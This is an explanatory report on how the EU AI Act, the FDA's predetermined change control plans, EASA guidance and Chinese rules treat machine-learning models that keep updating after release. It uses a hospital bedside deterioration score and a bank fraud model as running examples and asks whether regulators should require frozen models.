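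The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include products, and safety components of products, that an outside assessor must check under EU product law, and systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The bedside score would normally be high-risk because it would count as a medical device that needs an outside assessor. The fraud model would not be, because Annex III covers scoring people's creditworthiness but exempts the detection of financial fraud. If the bank began using the model's scores to decide on loans, the high-risk rules would apply.

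Under Article 15 of the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must remove or minimise the risk of biased outputs "influencing input for future operations". They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. This 2024 wording is unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

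Article 15 doesn't specify how much a feedback loop may distort the data or which remedy developers must use. The developer of the bedside score could, for example, use a hold-out group or exclude patients who had an alert from the updates.

The Act's wording also fits the problem imperfectly, because it defines input data as the data from which a system produces an output, while in hospitals and banks the feedback loops run mainly through the labels. A court would probably still apply the rule to labels, since the rule is specifically for systems that keep learning. Article 10 also requires developers to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

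Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate the training data. A per-event learner trains on every labelled event, so this duty lasts as long as the model keeps learning. The general rule on attacks concerns "unauthorised third parties". It is unclear whether that includes a gang that reports genuine payments as fraud from its own accounts, since the bank gave it access to the reporting channel.

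### Changes that the provider declares in advance

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system already in use is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a learning system that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation. The instructions for use must also describe these planned changes.

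The exemption covers planned changes to the system "and its performance", so stating only that the score will keep learning from patients should not be enough. The provider would also have to state how performance may change, for example that the score will always catch at least 78% of deteriorating patients. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be.

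It is also unclear what counts as one change. A single update to the bedside score will almost never affect its compliance, but a year's 14,600 updates together might. If assessors considered each update separately, the score could change by any amount without a substantial modification, which would be a legal form of bio-creep. It is more sensible to compare the current version with the one the assessor examined.

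Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale under a written plan, collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life to check that it still complies. The results feed into the provider's risk management. A provider with reason to think the system no longer complies must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Providers must also keep automatic logs for at least six months. For a per-event learner, staff can use the logs to explain an old decision only if they can replay the updates from them.

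Users must be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. For the bedside score, a sensible safe state would be the last tested snapshot with learning switched off, because removing the score would leave patients without alerts.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them because technical standards and national systems of assessment were late, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected. The duties for the uses in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

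The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The bedside score would remain covered because it is itself a device.

Another change, which could matter more for the score, lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements for some products if existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Limiting the rule on feedback loops would be hard to justify because, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, EU device law has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that keep learning.

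### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA has worked out advance approval in more detail. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. Once the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts. The recommendations are not binding.

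In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. For each one, it states whether the change will be automatic or involve a person, whether it will be the same on all devices or differ between hospitals, and how often it will occur. Retraining on new data to improve accuracy is a typical example. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

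In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The test data must stay separate from the training data. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the previous one and the original to guard against bio-creep. If a change fails testing and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will tell users about updates, watch for harm in particular groups of patients and, where applicable, return to an earlier version.

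In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. A self-updating score could cross the plan's limits before anyone noticed, so it has to stop learning automatically when it reaches them.

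### Continuous learning under a change control plan

The 2024 guidance covers devices that update automatically (also called continuous learning) and allows continuous changes during use. It calls these devices more complex, suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, confirm that the 2025 version still calls for manufacturers to state whether changes are automatic and how frequent they will be. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan covers only specified changes and is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

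The openness to continuous learning is so far mostly theoretical. All six of the FDA's worked examples are hypothetical, and none describes a device that updates itself in use. In late 2024 FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. *AEGIS*, which counts over 1,500 authorised machine-learning devices by June 2026, describes marketed devices as "generally locked after authorization". None of these accounts identifies an authorised device that learns in use, though one may exist.

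Few manufacturers use change control plans, even for ordinary retraining. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them in only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%), as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 72% of the plans, public information covered all four elements the researchers looked for.

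One manufacturer has used such a plan for Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a scheduled update in which the developers retrained the model and tested it on patients who were not in the training data. To pass review, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) and specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared). The developers also checked that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups.

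### What the bedside score could declare in advance

A learner with few adjustable numbers could fit such a plan. Suppose the bedside score keeps a frozen model and learns only the two numbers used in recalibration. The plan might limit the multiplier to between 0.8 and 1.25 and the added number to between −0.5 and 0.5. A patient whose frozen estimate is 10% could then receive any score from 3.7% to 22%.

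The regulator might find that range too wide, but it could at least test it. If the alarm threshold stays fixed, each setting is equivalent to a higher or lower threshold on the frozen score. The share of deteriorating patients caught and the share of false alarms must therefore lie between the lowest and highest results at the four corners of the permitted range. The manufacturer can measure those four results on test patients before authorisation, and the limits will hold for later patients as far as the test patients represent them.

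This method doesn't extend to a model that adjusts all its weights. With 47 features, as in the intensive-care simulations, the permitted range would have about 140 trillion corners, and the worst result might not be at any of them. A Hoeffding tree is even harder to check, because it can add branches that nobody listed in advance. Its manufacturer would have to rely on a test before each release.

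The hospital has time for such a test, since a computer can check a new version in much less than the 36 minutes between updates. But a year of updates would mean 14,600 tests on the same patients, and the score would gradually become biased toward them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this kind of bias when they reuse test data.

Applied to the bedside score, the rules would probably work out as follows:

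| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration within tested limits | A plan could cover it | The provider could fix it in advance |
| Unlimited updates to all weights | Probably too vague for a plan | Probably too vague for the exemption |
| Score starts predicting deterioration a day earlier | New application | New assessment if it alters the intended purpose |
| Hospital changes its definition of "deteriorated" | Probably a new application, because the protocol no longer applies | New assessment if it was unplanned and affects compliance |

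The last two rows correspond to examples in the FDA's guidance. In one, a retrained intensive-care alarm turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer needs a new application to claim this ability. In the other, the manufacturer of software for ventilator settings needs a new application because it has to define correct answers by a different standard from the one in its plan. A per-event learner could undergo the second kind of change without anyone deciding to make it. If a hospital changed how staff record deterioration, the model would start learning from the new labels with the next patient.

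The bank's fraud model is not a medical device, and the AI Act exempts it from the high-risk list, so neither regime requires anyone outside the bank to approve its updates. EU financial services law on internal governance still applies to the bank. If the device rules did apply, the bank could declare its hourly releases, critical cases and limits on the weights. The plan would have to cover adding a new class for refund scams, and using the scores to judge borrowers would make the model a new product.

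### Aviation

The AI Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has instead published a concept paper, now in its second issue, that previews what it will expect of machine learning. It covers learning from labelled data in depth, sets initial objectives for learning without labels, and leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to a later issue.

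Its main requirement is "learning assurance", which is evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. This evidence suits a model that finishes learning before approval. If the model updated in flight, the evidence would describe an earlier version. Under this approach, each of the bank's hourly releases and each update to the bedside score would need fresh evidence.

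EASA is cautious even about models trained in advance. Aviation ranks components by how serious a failure would be, from level A, the most critical, downwards. Initially, EASA will not accept models trained on labelled data at levels A or B, and it will accept those trained without labels only at level D. It has limited experience of such models in operation and lacks ways to show that they meet the hardest objectives. Both reasons are stronger for a model that keeps learning in flight.

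EASA also expects systems to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. If a model on an aircraft did learn in flight, investigators would need to recover the exact version running at the time of the accident, using a snapshot and a log of every later update.

### Should regulators require frozen models?

China is the clearest example of a country that requires models to stay fixed. Its medical device regulator doesn't allow adaptive learning in use and requires that the same input always give the same result, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Changes to the algorithm normally require a new review. Retraining on new data also requires one if performance changes by a statistically significant amount. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked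 versions.

Strict freezing has advantages. Everyone knows which model made a decision, and testers can study it for as long as they need. False labels, hostile reports and wind-up can't change it. Doctors can learn from experience when to overrule it, without an update making that experience out of date. A manufacturer that wants to improve the model has to show someone the new version first.

The main objection to locking is that a frozen model can become dangerous. The frozen COVID-19 score, for example, underestimated later patients' chances of survival. A long approval process then keeps the worse model in use while a better one waits, a problem that *A decade of review* also attributes to locking.

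Regulators may not hear about harm from a model's gradual decline. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture such a decline because it is not a reportable event. A manufacturer has to justify changing its model but may have nothing to file if it lets the model decay. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* similarly warns that the gap in EU device law may lead manufacturers to freeze their models.

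The evidence that models decay strongly supports allowing updates, but only weakly supports allowing one after every event. The COVID-19 score needed only occasional recalibration, and on the bank transfers a model retrained monthly beat every per-event learner. A hospital or bank could usually get most of the benefit by running a frozen model and replacing it with a new version after tests, which change control plans already permit. Learning in use is easier to justify where conditions change within minutes and labels arrive immediately, as in controlling a machine, but there a bad update can also do harm before anyone can step in.

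Frozen models also need monitoring, whatever regulators decide about updates. Article 72 will require it for high-risk systems in the EU, whether or not they keep learning. In the United States, Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after release. Some stakeholders say its existing powers are enough. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of these devices after release.
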